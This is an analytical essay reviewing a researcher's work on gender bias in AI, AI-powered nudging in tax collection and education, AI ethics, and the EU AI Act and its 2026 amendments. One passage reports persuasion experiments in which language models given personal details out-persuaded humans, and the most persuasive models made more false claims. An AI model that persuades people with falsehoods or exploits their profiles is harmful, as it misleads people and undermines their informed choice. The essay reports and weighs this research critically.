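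The Telos article also casts some doubt on the coding in the journal study. According to Telos, EU strategies contain no direct reference to equality between men and women and support it only through the United Nations' goals, but Guevara-Gómez and colleagues count the passage about those goals as an explicit reference. They do not report how often the three coders agreed before comparing notes, which would be useful to know if readers can disagree about how to code that passage.

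In her *Revista de Occidente* essay, Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo names three possible sources of bias: data, algorithms and hardware. By hardware she means a system's appearance, voice and name. She thinks bias in hardware rarely discriminates as severely as the other two but is still very harmful. On data, she says that face recognition succeeded with almost all white men but with only 35% of women of colour. She seems to have mistaken an error rate for a success rate. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. The worst of them misclassified 35% of darker-skinned women. It was therefore right for 65% of them, compared with more than 99% of lighter-skinned men, which is a smaller gap than she reports but still a very large one.

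Her main example is a program that Amazon tried out in 2014 to score job applicants' CVs. Amazon withdrew it after finding that it scored men higher than women. She explains that the program had learned from the CVs of earlier applicants, who were mostly men, and treated being a man as a sign of suitability.

A surplus of men is not enough to produce this result. Suppose a company received 900 applications from men and 100 from women and hired one in ten of each. A program that compared the people hired with the people rejected would find that men and women were hired at the same rate. But a program that saw only the successful CVs would see 90 men and ten women, and might treat male CVs as the model to match. Telos describes Amazon's program as the second kind, which learned what an ideal employee looks like from ten years of hiring. And if managers had turned down good female applicants,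 even a complete and accurate record of their decisions would teach the program to do the same.

She proposes that the developers first make the data representative and then instruct the algorithm to cancel the variable "man" if it links that variable to getting the job. But a program can discriminate without such a variable, as the dispute over race and COMPAS also showed. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Amazon's program gave lower ratings to female first names and to terms such as "Women's College". Reuters reported in 2018 that engineers had made the program neutral towards particular terms but could not be sure it would not penalize others.

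Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo partly anticipates this, because she wants to neutralise any characteristic that could identify an applicant as a man. But many such characteristics are also relevant to the job. An unbroken career is more common among men, since women more often take parental leave, but it can also mean more experience. Someone has to decide how much it should count, however thoroughly the data is cleaned. It is more practical to run the program on past applicants and check whether equally qualified men and women get the same scores. To do this, the company has to keep a record of which applicants are women instead of deleting it.

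### Gender in the AI Act

The AI Act contains little of the wording sought in the 2021 study. In a feminist analysis, *Gender in a stereo-(gender)typical EU AI law*, the Brussels-based legal researcher Karagianni (2025) found the phrase "gender equality" three times, twice in the preamble and once in an article on voluntary codes of conduct. The preamble also mentions discrimination against women, but the Act does not mention transgender or non-binary people.

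Counting words is as unreliable here as it was in the 2021 study. Under the Act, software that filters job applications or rates candidates is high-risk, so its provider must examine the data for bias and correct it. The maker of a program like Amazon's would have to look for bias against women even though the rule does not mention them. Karagianni is more persuasive about the duties the Act lacks. It does not require audits of how a system treats people who face several kinds of discrimination at once, such as black women, and it does not require diverse development teams. She also thinks it gives victims of discrimination too little redress. Guevara-Gómez and colleagues were more cautious about diverse teams. They found no consistent evidence that adding women to a team reduces stereotypes, and thought designers' ideas about gender matter whatever their own sex.

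The Act contains almost nothing on the gender of technology. It requires a public chatbot to make clear that it is a machine, but ISSA can do that without changing its feminine design, including its eyelashes.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, and one change comes close to the rules on AI and gender that the authors had requested. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new prohibited uses among the amendments. The European Commission announced in May, when negotiators reached agreement, that these would include "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The ban takes effect on 2 December 2026. Karagianni had criticised the original Act for failing to deal with sexualised deepfakes, which she regards as a form of violence against women. The amendments also widen the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. Data on ethnicity have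 special protection under the GDPR, so this change could help a company find out whether its software is unfair to black women in particular.

The same law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The date for stand-alone systems, which include most recruitment software, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation. Until then, applicants have to rely on older laws, which can be effective. In *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act through a Gender Lens*, Karagianni describes an Italian case against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose software downgraded riders who did not cancel a shift at least 24 hours ahead. The court found this discriminatory and contrary to labour law because the software made no exception for illness, emergencies or strikes. Karagianni points out that a woman with severe period pain often could not have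 given a day's notice either.

### The survey of chief information officers

The 2021 study ended by suggesting that researchers also study the public servants behind the strategies. Criado and de Zarate-Alcarazo (2022), in *Technological frames, CIOs, and Artificial Intelligence in public administration*, surveyed the chief information officers (heads of IT) of Spain's largest local governments. These officials tended to focus on the technical side of introducing AI and often overlooked some of its social, political and ethical problems. The article's abstract does not give the sample size, response rate, questions or any percentages, so it is unclear how strong the tendency was.

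A survey like this can show what heads of IT think of when asked about AI, but not how their software treats residents. Their answers may also reflect a division of labour in which a council's lawyers deal with discrimination and privacy while the IT department keeps the system running. That would be less worrying than nobody being responsible for those questions. Interviews with the legal and social services departments of the same councils would show which is the case. Criado and de Zarate-Alcarazo describe the study as exploratory and reasonably offer it as a source of hypotheses for others to test.

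Criado had already surveyed chief information officers in the national governments of Mexico and Spain for *Chief information officers' perceptions about artificial intelligence* (2021), written with other colleagues. More recently, Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen also treated AI in government as more than a technical matter. Their *AI-augmented government transformation* (2025) studies it as a change in how public organisations work. Spain's federation of municipalities takes a similar view in a practical guide for local authorities. The guide's central idea, according to the government's open-data site datos.gob.es (2026), is that AI is also an organisational, legal, ethical and cultural issue. But the guide is another policy document, so it is not evidence of whether the heads of IT who answered in 2022 have since changed their priorities.

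## Her arguments on nudging, the necessity of AI and the EU AI Act

If the people who run public IT systems overlook ethical problems, this matters most when a system is meant to change how citizens behave. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo (2023) considers such systems in *Políticas conductuales inteligentes*. She uses the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's definition of a nudge as an intervention that affects people's behaviour while fully preserving their freedom of choice. The usual comparison is with a satnav, which suggests a route but does not penalise drivers who ignore it.

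Nudges exploit the mental shortcuts people use to make most decisions. Some reword a choice, some appeal to the wish to do what others do, and some rely on inertia, as when a canteen puts the healthiest food where it is easiest to reach. She calls policies that combine nudges with AI "intelligent behavioural policies". She takes the most widely used procedure for designing nudges and asks what AI could add at each step. She offers no working example from government, where AI was not yet widespread.

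### AI in the tax office

The procedure comes from the Behavioural Insights Team, which the British government set up in 2010. Officials define a goal, study the context, intervene and evaluate the result. The intervention should be easy, attractive, social and timely. Her main example is getting people to pay their taxes, although she doesn't apply it to every step.

Officials define the goal by deciding which behaviour to change, by how much and how soon. AI could follow debates on social media, detect the emotions in them and predict a policy's effects before anyone pays for it. A tax office might learn this way that self-employed people are furious about a new form, but it would be reading their posts to do so. Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo also warns that biased data could exaggerate some groups' problems and hide others'.

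Officials have usually studied the context of a behaviour by sending staff to watch people where it occurs. Software that recognises faces and objects could replace some visits and cut costs. For taxes, she suggests AI could detect who tends to avoid paying, look for patterns in their profiles, and analyse their writing and emotions to find out why. It could also combine the emotional data with tax and employment records. She lists loss of privacy and freedom, opacity and the dehumanisation of work among the risks of this step.

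The intervention could become easier if a chatbot explained the form and people could finish it with one button. As evidence that ease matters, she cites a German trial in which making a green electricity tariff the default increased its number of customers tenfold. To make paying attractive, the office could tailor its messages to each person's preferences or enter everyone who pays in a lottery. For the social element, it could tell people how many others pay, using AI to get more detailed percentages than officials could previously obtain.

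She translates "timely" as *preciso*, "precise", and uses it broadly, to cover both sending a reminder ten days before a fine is due, which has been effective, and using AI to judge whether someone is in the mood to receive it. The office could also stress immediate costs and benefits, such as the share of evaders it catches or the number of children whose schooling taxes pay for. She adds two risks at this step, a digital divide and a loss of public trust.

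AI would change evaluation most by making it continuous, so officials could correct a campaign while it was running. She warns that this could also make them dependent on an opaque system. If the same software chose the letters and measured their success, for example, officials might not be able to explain why one neighbourhood received harsher letters than another.

### Her verdict on intelligent nudges

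Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo considers privacy the most important problem that AI itself brings to nudging. Personalisation needs a lot of data, which is hard to anonymise, and software can infer things people have never disclosed, such as their sexual orientation from the films they like.

She also worries that AI could threaten autonomy by making the effects of nudging large. Defenders of nudging often argue that it is compatible with liberal democracy because its effects are moderate. She compares the stronger nudging that AI could make possible to being forced onto a one-way motorway with few exits. In education, a system could profile pupils and exploit their biases to "invite" certain groups into certain jobs. Pupils could decline, but they might not notice that the system had narrowed their options.

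She concludes that there are serious doubts about whether intelligent behavioural policies are compatible with Western liberal democratic principles. She does not call for a ban and thinks the policies could improve people's lives, but unless governments design and use them ethically, she argues, they would deepen "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economy that profits from data about people's behaviour. She doesn't specify how much data or influence would make a nudge unacceptable, so an official would still not know whether to approve a particular proposal.

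Her account of free choice is also unclear. Shortly after giving Sunstein's definition, she calls nudges "coercive mechanisms" aligned with the values of liberal democracies. Coercion penalizes refusal, so a nudge can't be coercive under that definition. She probably meant "non-coercive", which would fit the rest of the sentence.

Taxes are an awkward example because people are legally required to pay them. Most of what AI adds in this example happens before the tax office sends a letter. Identifying evaders and linking their emotions to their tax and employment records is surveillance, whatever the letter says, and taxpayers who ignore the letter still cannot opt out of the profile. An ordinary reminder requires only a name, an address, an amount and a date, so it raises few of her objections.

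### Do nudges and personalisation work?

Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo says nudges have proved effective, citing among other evidence a British trial of tax letters by Michael Hallsworth and colleagues (2017). The most successful letter told late payers that nine in ten people paid on time and that they were in the small minority who had not. It raised the share who paid within 23 days by about five percentage points. Everyone in that group received the same wording, so the tax office needed no emotional profiles.

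Such a large effect is unusual. In *RCTs to Scale*, Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with all the trials run by two large American nudge units, one of them the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office. The units' 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the published nudges raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points, compared with only 1.4 for the units' nudges. DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of the gap to publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour successes over failures.

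The same year, researchers also disagreed about the nudging literature as a whole. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found a moderate average effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data, correcting for publication bias, and found no good evidence of any average effect, although they accepted that particular nudges might work. The units' results are a better guide for governments because they include the failures. They suggest that a typical nudge is cheap and slightly useful. This weakens her case for intelligent nudging, but it also means that AI would have to make nudges far more effective to produce her motorway.

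Experiments with language models give mixed evidence on whether personalisation could do that. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a human or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it was about as persuasive as a human.

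Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran a much larger test, with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Personalisation added only about half a point on a 100-point scale of agreement. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to fill its answers with information, had much larger effects, but the most persuasive models also made more false claims. Both studies measured opinions, and someone who agrees that taxes are fair may still pay late. But the larger study suggests that a tax office would gain little from profiling citizens' emotions, and that Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo should worry at least as much about a chatbot that tells everyone the same persuasive falsehoods.

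### Whether AI is necessary

The nudging article mostly accepts that governments will adopt AI, but her essay *Una ética para la inteligencia artificial*, written for the winter 2023–24 issue of the Spanish journal *Papeles*, does not (Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, 2024). In it she rejects two assumptions she finds in almost every debate about AI: that its adoption is inevitable, and that it is neutral, so any good or harm depends on how people use it. In 2020 she herself had thought human enhancement was probably inevitable. She now argues that AI is inherently political, so adopting it means committing to a political project, which a society can refuse. She supports this argument with three values.

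The first is freedom. In the nudging article she used the liberal idea of freedom as the absence of interference, but in the essay she turns to the republican tradition, in which a person is free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes suffers no interference but is still a slave. She argues that companies which collect data on every part of people's lives hold similar power over them, even if they never use it. Freedom in this sense requires control over that power. The republican idea also explains better than the liberal one what could be wrong with a nudge that anyone may refuse.

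Ortiz de Zárate argues that feminism requires more than better data. She repeats the example of Amazon's recruitment program and cites Buolamwini and Gebru's tests of face analysis software, this time with the right figures. She attributes these faults to a science and an industry that treat the white Western man as the standard person, and denies that they are isolated. She concludes that a just society has to question the whole AI project as well as correct its biases.

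Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo argues that ecologism requires people to count the resources AI uses and the waste it produces before they call it green. She objects to words such as "the cloud", which conceal mines, cargo ships, data centres and electronic waste dumped in Ghana and Pakistan. Data centres used 2.7% of the EU's electricity in 2018, and she cites a forecast that their share could reach 6% in 2030 if efficiency fails to keep pace with demand.

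Several of her figures concern much more than AI. She says merchant shipping caused 3.1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2017, but those ships also carried grain, oil and clothes. She quotes an estimate that training GPT-3 emitted 500 tonnes, as much as driving to the Moon and back, though an ordinary petrol car would emit about 150 tonnes on that trip. Her concern about growth is better founded, since the International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centres would roughly double their electricity use by 2030, mainly because of AI.

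One can agree that AI is political and still defend its use. Refusing AI is political too, because it leaves decisions with loan officers and tax inspectors, who also have biases and power. Republicans usually fight domination by subjecting power to law. Requiring a bank to explain its refusals and answer to a court removes much of its power to dominate applicants. Some biases can also be corrected without rebuilding science. When Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini (2019) retested the face programs for *Actionable Auditing*, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 21% to under 2%.

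Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo could answer that a more accurate program also makes it easier to track black women, and that accuracy does not settle whether a city should install it. That answer is persuasive for particular uses, which a city or parliament can refuse, but less so for AI as a whole, because Spain cannot stop other countries from developing it and would feel many of the effects anyway.

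### Her comments on the AI Act

Her public comments on regulation are more moderate than the essay. When negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, Ortiz de Zárate told Science Media Centre Spain (2023) that the deal was good news for all Europeans and that she hoped other countries would follow. She said the law had to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology and specific enough to prevent and punish serious abuses, and that time would tell whether it was effective. She had also written about the regulation for the newspaper ABC that spring. Science Media Centre lists only one other comment from her, on detecting Alzheimer's disease with ChatGPT's algorithms, so it has none on the final Act or its amendments.

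In the comment, she approves of strict requirements for AI in areas such as border control. In the essay, published weeks later, she asks whether using AI to control borders, issue visas or grant loans is compatible with freedom at all. The Act permits all of these uses under conditions, which is consistent with her comment but may not meet the standard in her essay.

She told the centre that the EU would ban "the use of AI to modify people's behaviour". A ban that broad would outlaw every intelligent nudge, but the one in Article 5 is much narrower. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban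 can apply even without intent to manipulate. A separate ban protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable.

Her summary of the rules on live facial recognition was more accurate. She said the agreement seemed to ban it, with exceptions for cases such as terrorism, kidnapping and human trafficking. The ban covers police use in public places. *The EU AI Act Prohibited AI Practices* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes a further exception for identifying suspects in serious crimes. Police may also search recorded video for a face, under the rules for high-risk systems.

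*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal, which she cites in the nudging article, did not ban emotion recognition. The final Act prohibits emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is high-risk, according to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so software that looks for anger in written complaints falls outside the definition.

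Her comment does not discuss general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which the agreement also covered. Their providers must document how they built a model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers lists harmful manipulation as one of those risks, which is relevant to her worries about large-scale influence. Only official technical standards can give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the Act, so following the code does not. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any such standards for these models.

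### The timetable in late 2026

The July 2026 amendments to the Act are in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. European Parliament Research gives these dates for the main rules:

- 2 February 2025: the original prohibitions
- 2 August 2025: general-purpose models, and most of the rules on penalties
- 2 August 2026: most other rules
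- 2 December 2026: the prohibitions added by the Omnibus
- 2 December 2027: stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules partly because the standards that tell companies how to comply were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. The Omnibus also relaxed a duty relevant to Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo's research on officials. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support that understanding.

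The new ban on nudification apps covers only realistic images of identifiable people. The ban also applies to AI that makes child sexual abuse material, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A provider breaks the law if it sells a system for either purpose, or if its system foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and lacks adequate safeguards.

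### Would the Act forbid her nudges?

The Act would not forbid most of these nudges. A letter that truthfully tells a late payer what percentage of neighbours have paid does not deceive anyone, and paying a tax that is due is hardly a significant harm. The lottery, the simpler form and the reminder are lawful for the same reason. A letter that invented the percentage would be deceptive, but the ban on manipulation would apply only if the letter also caused significant harm.

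The data analysis behind the letter is more doubtful. Analysing taxpayers' voices on a helpline for emotion counts as "emotion recognition" under the Act and would be high-risk, but analysing their written messages does not. If the office used personality profiles alone to predict who would commit tax fraud, which is a crime in Spain above €120,000, it could breach a separate ban on predicting crime from profiles. Looking for undeclared income would be less likely to breach that ban. Under the Act's preamble, tax authorities' administrative proceedings do not count as high-risk law enforcement, so much of her example would fall outside the strict rules even after December 2027.

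Her example from education comes closest to a prohibited practice. A system that exploited poor pupils' circumstances to steer them away from university could cause them lasting financial harm without their noticing, and a school could not lawfully use their facial expressions to do it. But a careers website that openly recommended courses to match a pupil's marks would probably be lawful. Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices*. Enforcement has provided little guidance. In early 2026, a year after the first prohibitions took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced action under them.

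Data protection law is a bigger obstacle to her tax office. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that a system the AI Act allows may still be unlawful if its operator has no legal basis for processing personal data. An office that wanted to link citizens' social media posts to their tax returns would need such a basis and would have to show that the linking was necessary. That would be hard to show, because sending every late payer the same letter already works and personalisation adds little.
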